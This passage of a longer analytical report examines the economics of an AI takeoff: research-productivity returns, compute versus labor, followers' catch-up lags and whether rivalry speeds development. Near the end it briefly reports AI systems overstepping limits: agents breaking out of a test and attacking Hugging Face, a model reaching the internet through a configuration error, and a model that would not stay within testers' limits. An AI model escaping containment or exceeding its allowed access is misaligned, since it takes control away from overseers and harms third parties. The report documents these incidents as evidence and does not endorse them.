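*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out how much each new model must help with research for progress to keep accelerating with fixed compute and human labor. It does not assume that AI already does all the research. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score.

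They estimate that each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by about 15% to keep improvements from shrinking with each round. Their estimates imply that a 15% rise in research effort eventually makes algorithms about 15% more efficient too. Historically, a 15% gain in effective compute has raised a model's score by about one point. A one-point gain that raises research productivity by 15% would therefore eventually lead to another one-point gain.

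To estimate the actual gain, they compare two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. A gain of 15% a point would have required them to become roughly ten times as productive.

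Even 9% is probably too high. The fourfold figure comes from engineers' own estimates, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely exaggerated. A survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, found that technical workers thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which equals 2% to 4% a point over the same 16 points. Gains in engineering productivity also overstate the effect on research as a whole, because labor is only one of the inputs to research.

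The gain per point could now be higher than the 9% average. Suppose productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four. The average would still be 9%, but each of the last four points would have added 19%. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, so their calculation is better evidence about 2025 than about the next model.

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If AI labor and experiments were strict complements, more productive AI labor should have led OpenAI to move chips toward experiments instead. The shift suggests that AI labor can replace some other input, but that input could be human programmers rather than experiments, and the share may have started very small.

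More AI labor also has diminishing returns. In a METR test, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found some improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors had much steadier returns, at about $2,500 for each 1% speedup. The agents' results come from a single run, so they are only weak evidence, but they suggest that running more copies of a mediocre AI researcher may be a poor use of pooled chips.

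### Efficiency and capability

Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress that r combines. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much of that work it can do on a given number of chips. Both have to improve quickly for the loop to accelerate, and the slower one determines the pace. Progress has to wait for people to do the remaining tasks if capability lags, and the same chips have to cover more and more tasks if efficiency does.

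His central estimate of the return for capability is 3.45, well above the threshold of 1. He bases it on METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. He estimates that each time that length doubles, AI becomes able to do about 60% of the research work that previously needed people.

Efficiency is much closer to the threshold for acceleration, with an estimated return of 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). When Tadepalli ran simulations across the uncertainty in all his inputs, the loop accelerated in 49% of them. He warns against reading this as a 49% chance of an explosion, because the inputs are too uncertain to support a precise probability. The result depended mainly on how fast efficiency is improving, and existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. The loop accelerated in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the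 fifth with the fastest.

An efficiency return of 1.07 is lower than Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, and the earlier table shows how much that difference affects speed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithms have improved about as fast as research effort has grown, which also puts the return near 1. These two estimates near 1 rely partly on the same data about algorithms and headcounts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

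Tadepalli's model also changes the case for pooling, although he doesn't discuss mergers. If efficiency is the slower kind of progress, as it was in 80% of his simulations, research output eventually becomes proportional to the number of chips. If capability is slower, output becomes proportional to the number of human researchers, and extra chips stop helping. Merging the companies would then help mainly by bringing their staff together.

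However, the model leaves out experiments and includes compute only as the chips that run AI researchers. Its results therefore describe what AI labor could achieve if experiments didn't limit it, and they can't settle Whitfill and Wu's disagreement.

### Software that needs large models

Some software improvements only work well at large scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retrained older types of model with and without particular innovations. They estimate that algorithms for the main stage of training have improved about 2.5-fold a year at the size of frontier models but only 1.5-fold at small sizes. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains with plenty of training compute but small gains with little.

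Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the consequences with two simple rules. In the usual one, a model's capability, C, is the quality of the algorithms, A, times training compute, T. In an extreme alternative, good algorithms are useful only up to the amount of compute available:

C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose T is 100 and AI researchers improve A from 100 to 1,000. Capability rises tenfold under the usual rule but doesn't change under the alternative. If the alternative is right, a software explosion could produce much better algorithms that nobody has enough chips to use.

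If four developers each had a T of 100 and an A of 1,000, merging them would raise T to 400. This would increase capability fourfold under the usual rule but 16-fold under the alternative rule, because the larger project could also use more of what the algorithms offer. Reality presumably lies somewhere between the two, and the closer it is to the alternative rule, the stronger the case that concentration speeds takeoff.

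Developers may have found algorithms that favor large models because they expected to train large models. With a fixed number of chips, they would have more reason to look for methods that work well at small scale, as university researchers already do. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think that rapid progress on fixed compute may still be possible. The historical pattern comes from a period when developers' compute was growing fast, so it may be a poor guide to what they would find without that growth.

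### How fast one round can follow another

Even with plenty of chips and ideas, some research has to be done in sequence. If ten experiments each take a week, and each depends on the result of the last, the project takes ten weeks whether it has a thousand researchers or 20 million. Chan and colleagues, citing Philip Trammell's *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* (2026), warn that the usual equations may fail for very large workforces. The evidence for those equations comes from industries that improved by a few percent a year. Taken literally, the equations also imply that infinite labor would produce infinite progress in a finite time.

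A developer close to this limit would gain nothing by adding its rivals' AI researchers to its own. Extra chips could still help if they made each experiment finish sooner.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines a similar limit in the feedback loop itself: the "generation time", or how long one trip around the loop takes. The usual equations imply that if r stays above 1, capability becomes infinite by a particular date. Ord shows that this result, which few people take literally, requires the generation time to shrink rapidly toward zero. If it stays at three months, a developer gets only four generations a year. The improvement factor could increase with each generation, so growth could still be faster than exponential, but capability would remain finite.

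In the 17-month calculation, the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, the third takes 2.6 months and the ninth takes about two weeks. Training a leading model currently takes about three months, so from the third doubling onward, software quality has to double in less time than it takes to train one new model. Developers could manage this for a while by improving existing models instead of training new ones, but nobody knows how far that would take them.

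Ord argues that even if research effort were abundant, progress could still be limited by how quickly a developer completes each generation of AI. A merged project could shorten that time if it used its chips to finish training sooner rather than to train bigger models at the same speed. It could then keep accelerating after its smaller rivals had reached their limit. Ord also points out that models like Chan and colleagues' mostly describe AI becoming cheaper to run, so they may underestimate a process that also makes it more intelligent.

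### An experiment that could settle it

More historical data probably won't separate the effects of labor and compute, since developers have been adding both at once. Ho and Whitfill argue that experiments are now the best way to make progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a developer give its research teams random amounts of labor and experimental compute. Random assignment matters because managers normally give more of both to the teams with the most promising ideas.

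This would be expensive with human researchers, so they propose using AI labor instead. It would be even cheaper to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Doubling one input might reveal very little, however. In the formula from the start of this section, doubling labor alone raises research effort by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 46% if σ is 2. Ordinary differences between teams could easily hide a gap that small. With 100 times the labor, research effort doubles if σ is 0.5 and rises 30-fold if σ is 2. Few companies could hire 100 times as many people for an experiment, but a frontier developer could give some teams 100 times as many AI agents. Managers' guesses about the result would be much less useful, because none of them has run a team like that.

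The developer would also have to test each team's best ideas on a frontier-sized model. A team with many agents and few chips might get impressive results on small models that disappear on large ones. If so, Whitfill and Wu's frontier version would be more accurate, and developers with little compute would struggle to keep up however good their AI researchers became. If the ideas worked just as well on the large model, a rival with fewer chips would have a much better chance of keeping up.

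## How fast one developer's advances reach the others

A rival with fewer chips can also keep up by copying what the leader has discovered. If discoveries spread quickly, separate developers already work almost as one project, and merging them gains little. How quickly discoveries must spread for this to be true depends on how long the takeoff lasts.

Suppose four developers each make one useful discovery a month, with no duplicates among them, and every discovery takes four months to reach the other three. A merged project would have each discovery immediately.

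| Length of takeoff | Discoveries each separate developer has at the end | Discoveries a merged project has | Merged project's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 84 | 96 | 14% |
| 12 months | 36 | 48 | 33% |
| 6 months | 12 | 24 | 100% |
| 4 months | 4 | 16 | 300% |

In a two-year takeoff, the separate developers end up with most of what the merged project would know, but in a four-month takeoff, no discovery reaches a rival before the takeoff ends. Making discoveries faster doesn't change the share of the merged project's knowledge that the developers end up with, but copying them faster would. Kokotajlo and Davidson disagreed about how much copying would speed up.

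### How discoveries get out

Developers used to publish much more about their models. In 2019 OpenAI described the design, training data and algorithms of GPT-2, but it left almost all of that out of its 2023 paper on GPT-4. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) observed that efficiency improvements were by then spreading mainly through employees changing jobs.

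Even a secretive announcement helps rivals by showing them what is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Academics who knew only the outline of its design built a similar program within seven months, though it scored 80% on a standard test, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. Several companies also released similar models within months of OpenAI's o1, the first model that reasoned at length before answering.

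Some developers give away the model itself. Anyone can download an open model's parameters, the numbers that training produces, and run, study or modify the model. The developer can't take back a model it has released, but it can keep its next one closed. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a defense of open models in July 2024, but the company later moved toward closed ones. Baidu, a Chinese developer, moved toward open models after DeepSeek's success.

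Distillation, or training on a rival's outputs, works even when the rival's model is closed. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of doing this with its Claude models. One of them, MiniMax, allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude, or perhaps 100 billion tokens. That would be plenty, since DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens to train smaller models to do much of what its R1 model could. But the smallest of these models were much less capable than R1. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%.

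The last channel is theft. A competitor or a foreign government that stole a model's parameters would get its abilities all at once, without having to learn how to train it.

Most of these channels work in both directions. Large developers read academic papers, study open models and hire researchers from smaller rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, after adjusting for purchasing power. If both sides benefit equally from a new idea, a tenfold gap in compute remains just as wide. Distillation is the main exception, because the leader has less to gain from copying a weaker model. Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes up for a several-fold gap in compute, but not a tenfold one.

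If a leading developer used its best models only internally, rivals could no longer distill them or learn from them what was possible. Theft would still be possible, and employees could still leave for other companies. But if AI did most of the research, fewer people would know the important details, and the AI systems doing the research wouldn't move to rivals. Lags would therefore probably be longer in a secretive takeoff than they are today.

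### How far behind the followers are

Most measurements ask how long ago a closed model first did as well as today's best open one.

| Comparison | What the tests covered | Average or estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models, Epoch AI, October 2025 | many benchmarks | 3 months |
| Open and closed models since January 2026, Epoch AI, May 2026 | many benchmarks | 4 months |
| Chinese and American models since 2023, Epoch AI | many benchmarks | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |

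Newer results for particular skills show longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months in September 2026 on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, and six to seven months in October on cyber skills. These results cover much narrower abilities, so they don't show that the overall lag has grown since May.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on cyber tasks only. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, reported that they lagged closed models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released from January to September 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models that were four months older, and V4-Pro matched one that was five months older. The institute also had the models attack a simulated company network,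 a task it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released just under seven months earlier.

V4-Pro did worse on the network attack than that headline suggests. It fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and wasn't at the frontier even then. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer of those tests and because a model may stall from poor planning rather than a lack of cyber skills.

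Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, measured how long open models took to match the first closed model of each new type. For reasoning models, it took 8.5 months. For agents, which carry out long tasks using tools, it took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and six months to match GPT-5.2. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each new type of model. The Claude figure fits that trend much better than the GPT figure does, and the trend is based on only three types.

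All of these lags are backward-looking: they measure how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01) distinguishes them from the forward-looking gap, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. The two can differ a lot after a sudden improvement. In June 2026, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a closed model had reached that score only 3.4 months earlier, but by June the best closed model had scored 60.

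Cyber skills show the same pattern. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open model at cyber tasks when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest American models. CAISI and its British counterpart later tested Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models, and suggests distillation as a possible reason.

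Public benchmarks may also make open models look better than they are, because developers can train for the tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones and finds that the public ones understate open models' lag by almost a factor of two, so a four-month lag on public benchmarks would be closer to eight months. Part of the difference may arise because some of the outside companies that host open models for private tests run them badly.

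### What release dates hide

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. Cloutier and colleagues calculate a shorter delay of 114 days for a recent Anthropic model, assuming that training ended in mid-February 2026. A rival that copies the released model four months later could therefore be almost eight months behind the research:

research lag = release lag + leader's delay before release − follower's delay before release

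If the follower also waited a month before releasing its model, it would be about seven months behind.

A lag in releases can make a follower look further behind than it is, because a company may understand a new technique long before it has a model that uses it. Epoch AI reports a rumor that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method within about two weeks of the o1 announcement, but Anthropic's first reasoning model came out more than five months after that announcement. Even a company that understood a rival's methods on the day of release might need three months to train a new model with them, so much of a four-month lag could be training time.

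A follower can match a model's test scores without knowing how the leader trained it. Distillation, for example, can give the follower a model that answers like the leader's, but not the methods needed to build the next one. The most useful figure for the question of pooling would be the research lag between the leading closed developers, which nobody outside those companies can measure. Comparisons of open and closed models mostly describe followers with much less compute.

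### The falling cost of catching up

Followers with fewer chips can catch up because matching an existing capability gets cheaper. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, estimated how quickly the required training compute falls. The method has three steps:

1. Choose a score on the Artificial Analysis index.
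2. List the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model.
3. Fit a line through those models to get the yearly fall in compute.

The median fall across scores was 16-fold a year. A weighted average that favored scores with better data was about 60-fold. The researcher's overall guess was 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 200-fold.

Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba allow a rough check. The second came out about seven and a half months after the first and performed better with about a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance would fall at least 40-fold in a year.

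The estimates are fragile because each line is fitted to only a few models. The estimated yearly fall is twofold at one score and 30,000-fold at another. A critic pointed out that some of the early models, such as xAI's Grok 3, had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms, so later models could easily match them with less. Leaving out Grok 3 and a large Meta model reduced the weighted average to 44-fold but left the median at 16-fold. The method also doesn't count the compute used to answer questions, which tends to be higher for newer models.

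Other estimates are lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three that put the efficiency gain at around three- or fourfold a year. Epoch AI's best guess for all software progress in training is tenfold, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold. These figures partly measure how much algorithmic improvements help at the frontier. Followers also benefit from distillation and from knowing that the goal is achievable.

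The yearly rate determines how long a follower with a tenth of the leader's training compute needs to match a given model:

months of lag = 12 × ln(10) ÷ ln(yearly fall in required compute)

| Yearly fall in required compute | Lag with a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months |
| 10-fold | 12 months |
| 16-fold | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months |

For a developer with a tenth of the leader's training compute to stay only four months behind, the compute needed to reach a given capability would have to fall a thousandfold each year, which is hard to believe. Either the gap in training compute is usually smaller than tenfold, or the benchmarks overstate the followers' capabilities. If the real lag is eight months, the required fall is about 32-fold a year, well within MIRI's range.

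### Why cheaper training doesn't close the gap

The leader can use more efficient methods too. Pilz and colleagues describe this with a simple formula:

performance = f(g(spending))

Here g converts dollars into computation and f converts computation into a model's performance. Both improve over time, which has two effects. The *access effect* is that reaching a given performance costs less, so more developers can do it. For example, training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The *performance effect* is that the same spending buys a better model, which helps the largest spenders reach new capabilities first.

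For example, suppose a dangerous capability needs 1,000 units of effective compute. The leader has 100 units of physical compute and the follower has 10, and shared improvements in algorithms make each unit ten times as effective every year. The leader gets the capability after one year and the follower after two. By then, the leader has 10,000 units of effective compute, still ten times as many as the follower.

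If algorithms instead improve a hundredfold a year, the lag shrinks from 12 months to six, but the leader still has ten times as much effective compute. During rapid progress, a short lag can therefore mean a large gap in capability. The lag shrinks only because both developers get every improvement at once, unlike the developers in the earlier example, who share nothing.

Under the formula, followers can close the gap when performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget no longer improves them much. AI research is not obviously near such a ceiling.

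The gap may also widen, because large developers increase their spending faster and keep some of their algorithms secret. Epoch AI doubts that Chinese developers will narrow the gap much in the next two to three years, given US limits on chip exports and the scale of US data center construction. It also expects frontier companies to gain more from using their best AI systems as researchers, which could widen the gap further.

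### When the most compute doesn't win

People who expect the largest developers to stay ahead argue that a newcomer's better idea won't help it for long. The newcomer has to show the idea to customers or investors, and the large companies then copy it within months. They already have the chips to use it at full scale, while the newcomer would need a year or two to build comparable data centers. Software improvements that help more at larger scale add to the newcomer's disadvantage. The Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models also came from OpenAI or Google, which already had plenty of compute.

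But more compute hasn't always produced a better model. The next table uses Epoch AI's training compute estimates and capabilities index. The compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative.

| Model | Release | Training compute (trillion trillion operations) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 500 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 66 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 | 146.5 |
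| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148.2 |

Grok 4 used more than seven times as much compute as GPT-5 and scored slightly lower. Five months after Grok 4, DeepSeek came within a point of its score with less than 1% of its compute. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the order of these models could easily be wrong. But if compute alone determined the score, differences in compute this large should have produced clear differences in the scores.

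DeepSeek's result is weaker evidence that small developers can lead. Ten days after DeepSeek released V3.2, OpenAI released GPT-5.2, which scored 153.7. The compute figure for a final training run also excludes the experiments that led to it, including those a follower could skip because a rival had already done them. According to Epoch AI, every model to set a new high on its index since 2023 has come from the United States.

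Meta, by contrast, owned plenty of chips, but its Llama 4 models fell behind in 2025, and the company reportedly discussed abandoning the largest of them, Behemoth. In April 2026, after hiring many researchers, it released Muse Spark, which scored 155.1, within three points of a model OpenAI had released a month earlier. Meta's compute didn't prevent its failure, but it probably made recovery easier. A developer with a tenth as many chips might not have been able to make a second attempt.

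Compute therefore seems to determine which developers can stay near the frontier for years, while ideas and management determine much of their ranking. The five leading American developers differed less than threefold in compute at the end of 2025, and a well-run company can beat a larger one within that range. Pooling all five fleets would give a 3.5-fold gain, which is larger than any of the five's advantage over another but much smaller than the tenfold gap that Epoch AI doubts a follower can overcome.

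## Whether rivalry makes developers move faster

Pooling all five American fleets would also leave the merged project with no American rivals, which might give it less reason to hurry. Economists have studied for decades whether rivalry speeds up research in other industries, and their answers depend on details as small as whether a company pays for its research in advance or month by month.

### Two patent races

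Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modeled a race in which several identical companies want to make the same invention. The first to succeed gets the whole reward. Each company decides at the start how much to spend, and a bigger budget gives it a better chance of success in any given month. Its expected profit is:

V × h ÷ (a + h + r) − x

V is the reward, x is the budget, h is the company's own rate of success, a is its rivals' combined rate of success, and r is the interest rate. A new rival raises a, which makes the company more likely to lose after it has spent the money, so each company spends less. The invention still arrives sooner on average, because the new rival's efforts outweigh the others' cuts.

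Lee and Wilde (1980), in a reply with the same main title, changed one assumption. Their companies pay x every month until somebody wins, so Lee and Wilde write the expected profit, leaving out a fixed entry cost, as:

(V × h − x) ÷ (a + h + r)

When a new rival enters, the race now ends sooner, so every company has to keep spending for less time. Each company speeds up because a higher rate of spending is less of a burden than before and going slowly is more dangerous.

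The next table illustrates both models. It assumes that quadrupling a company's spending doubles its rate of success, and it ignores interest.

| | Loury | Lee and Wilde |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait with two companies | 24 months | 24 months |
| Average wait with four companies | 14 months | 9 months |
| Change in each company's spending | 25% less in total | 65% more per month |

Even in the second version, each company expects to spend about a third less in total, because the race ends so much earlier.

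AI developers spend money both ways. Long contracts for data centers resemble Loury's budget, since a company can't get the money back if a rival wins. Salaries and short-term chip rental are closer to Lee and Wilde's monthly payments. In both models, though, reducing the number of developers from four to two would delay the invention.

That result weakens the case for mergers less than it seems to, because neither model includes any benefit from combining the merging companies' chips and ideas. Both models also have only one prize, whereas an AI company that reaches a capability a few months late can still earn billions from it. Losing therefore matters less in AI, and the pressure to hurry is presumably weaker.

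If each company can run several projects, the number of companies may not affect the total amount of research. *The Invariance of R&D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, by Sah and Stiglitz, describes conditions under which this is true. Suppose a successful project earns money only if every other project fails, because two companies with the same invention would compete away the profit. A second success is then worthless whether it happens at a rival or at the same company, so one large company has the same reason to start another project as a newcomer does. This would support the idea that a merged AI project could keep four separate teams going.

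### Cutting corners to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models another way companies can respond to rivals: neglecting safety. In its game, each of n teams has a capability, c, between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, which works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

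A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad for the team as a disaster.

If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, every team chooses the same level of safety:

s = μ ÷ (n × e), up to a maximum of 1

Taking more risk makes a team more likely to win but makes its victory less likely to go well. When there are many teams, each is less likely to win, and only the winner's safety matters, so each has less to lose by taking risks.

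If everybody knows every team's capability, only the leader's advantage over the second team matters:

s = lead ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

If the leader were any more careful, the second team would benefit from cutting its own precautions and overtaking. Extra teams make the race more dangerous here too, because they tend to shrink the gap between the top two. The table gives the average chance of disaster from these formulas when μ is 1.

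| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows the capabilities | Everybody knows them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

Information raises the risk in every row, a result Armstrong and colleagues call surprising. A leader that knows it is only slightly ahead takes almost no precautions. AI developers are probably closer to the last column because they can test one another's models within hours of release, though they know much less about their rivals' internal work.

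These percentages don't measure how long the race takes, because the game determines only who wins and how careful the winner was. Estimating the effect of rivalry on takeoff speed also requires knowing how much time the precautions take. If safety work takes a tenth of a developer's schedule, dropping all of it makes the developer only about 11% faster. Rivalry could therefore make AI much more dangerous without speeding up its development much.

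### What happened in other industries

In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Aghion, Bloom and colleagues compared 311 British companies in 17 industries between 1973 and 1994. They measured competition by how thin profit margins were, and innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. Innovation first rose with competition and then fell, peaking where profits were about 5% of sales. To test whether competition was the cause, they used changes in competition that came from outside the companies, such as privatizations and the creation of the European single market.

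They explain this with two opposite effects. Companies that are level with each other innovate to escape the competition, so more competition makes them try harder. A company that is far behind can expect only thin profits when it catches up, so more competition makes it give up. Hashmi (2013) repeated the analysis with American manufacturers and found a mildly negative relationship instead. He suggested that American industries had fewer closely matched companies than British ones.

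By that logic, rivalry should speed up AI, because the leaders are close together. *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the best public models from OpenAI and Anthropic were tied at about 174 on Epoch AI's capabilities index in late November. The logic applies to AI better than the numbers behind it do. An AI developer might make no profit because it is investing heavily, rather than because competition has pushed down its prices, so its profit margin is a poor measure of rivalry.

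Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, modeled the market for computer processors, which had only two important companies. They fitted the model to data from 1993 to 2004, then simulated the market without AMD. In the simulation, Intel's processors improved 4.2% faster, but customers were worse off by about $12 billion a year because prices were higher.

In the simulation, Intel keeps innovating without AMD partly because processors last for years, so its new chips must compete with the old ones already in people's computers. AI companies mostly rent out access to their models, so their customers don't own last year's version, and a monopolist could switch it off. The pressure to innovate from older products would therefore be weaker in AI, although free open models might partly replace it.

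*Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics* (Igami and Uetake, 2020) comes closest to addressing AI mergers. It studies hard disk makers, whose number fell from about a dozen to three between 1996 and 2016. In the model fitted to this history, a company's incentive to innovate rises steeply as the number of companies goes from one to three, then levels off. The paper concludes that regulators' informal rule of blocking mergers when only three companies are left is about right.

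If AI worked the same way, merging five American developers into three would hardly affect their incentives, and merging them into one would weaken them a lot. But hard disks have no equivalent of the software feedback loop, so a hard disk maker that fell a year behind could catch up at its old speed. An AI developer in that position might find that the leader had become much faster.

The last two studies differ on what happens when a company loses its only rival, even though both concern computer hardware. Both results come from simulations because the outcome could not be observed. Goettler and Gordon's 4.2% is far smaller than the gain from pooling, which could make the leader up to 1.9 times as fast with λ at 0.5.

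### What developers did in 2026

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped from its published safety rules a commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' game follows much the same rule when everyone's capability is known.

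The change is good evidence that rivalry affects what developers will promise. It is weaker evidence that rivalry affects how fast they move, because the old promise would have slowed Anthropic only if its safeguards had fallen short.

In the July letter on pacing, employees at several companies described the same pressure, calling it "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). OpenAI nevertheless slowed down alone twice in the next three months.

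The first pause followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then let each project resume once it was safe, and wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs continued while the largest planned ones stayed on hold. The largest run restarted on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

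The second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* says the pause covered internal use of frontier models and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company used the pause to have teams of agents try to escape, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on October 1.

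OpenAI also canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within the limits its testers set, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The cancellation didn't necessarily slow research, and the public waited at most seven weeks longer for a new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out on November 17. Safety may not have improved much in between. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the newer model "seems pretty misaligned".

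Rivals released models in the meantime. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight releases between November 9 and 18, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, three of Google's Gemini 4 models and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max. Fable 5.2 overtook a Gemini model on Artificial Analysis's index, and PYMNTS wrote in *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* that "the frontier changed hands again this week".

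*एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), an article in the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala, counts 12 major releases by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta from October 7 to November 18, out of 44 so far that year. The 12 releases average two a week, compared with 0.8 a week before October 7. The count treats cheap, small models the same as flagships, so it is better evidence of more frequent product launches than of faster research.

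It is also hard to show that anyone hurried because OpenAI had paused. Fable 5.2's training data ends in June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face incident, so Anthropic had probably started work on it before OpenAI's first pause. Anthropic could still have moved up the release date or shortened the later stages of training.

Anthropic then delayed its own next flagship model by putting off pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a lot of text, from November until January. It has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security work, and UA.News reports that it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its security by then. Smaller research projects continue, which will make up for some of the lost time. The February policy didn't require any of this, because Anthropic was level with OpenAI and so had no significant lead.

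So rivalry doesn't rule out a short pause that a company considers necessary, but nobody has tried a long one. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reports that on the day Anthropic announced its delay, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for shared limits or a global agreement. It mentions no matching delay at either company.

Huamani reports that four subscribers to products from Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind sued less than a week after the heads of those companies endorsed a slower pace in September. The subscribers claim that the companies illegally agreed to make AI progress more slowly than they would under competition. They say they object only to rivals slowing down together, not to a company slowing down by itself. Their case assumes that rivalry speeds up AI, an assumption no court has yet examined.

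By December, the only joint commitments with deadlines concerned oversight. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that signatories to a voluntary agreement with the White House promised to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the year and adopt minimum internal controls by the end of January. None of the milestones it lists limits the speed of AI development.

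### Whether the frontier slowed

The published scores show no slowdown. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives OpenAI's September flagship a score of 166 on Epoch AI's index. The best models reached about 174 in November, a gain of eight points in 75 days. At that rate, the top score would rise 39 points in a year, compared with a trend of about 15.

Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as new results come in, so scores from different editions aren't strictly comparable and don't establish that AI progress more than doubled in speed. If recalculation accounted for three of the eight points, the yearly rate would fall to 24 points.

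The uncertainty in a single model's score is larger than the effect of any of the pauses. In the data for Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the range for Google's Gemini 3 Pro is 151.5 to 158.4, about seven points. At the normal rate, two weeks of progress adds 0.6 points and six weeks adds 1.7. Even if the rate of progress had permanently halved in September, the shortfall would take about 11 months to reach seven points.

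Releases also lag behind research by months, so a run that OpenAI postponed in August might not affect the public frontier until 2027.

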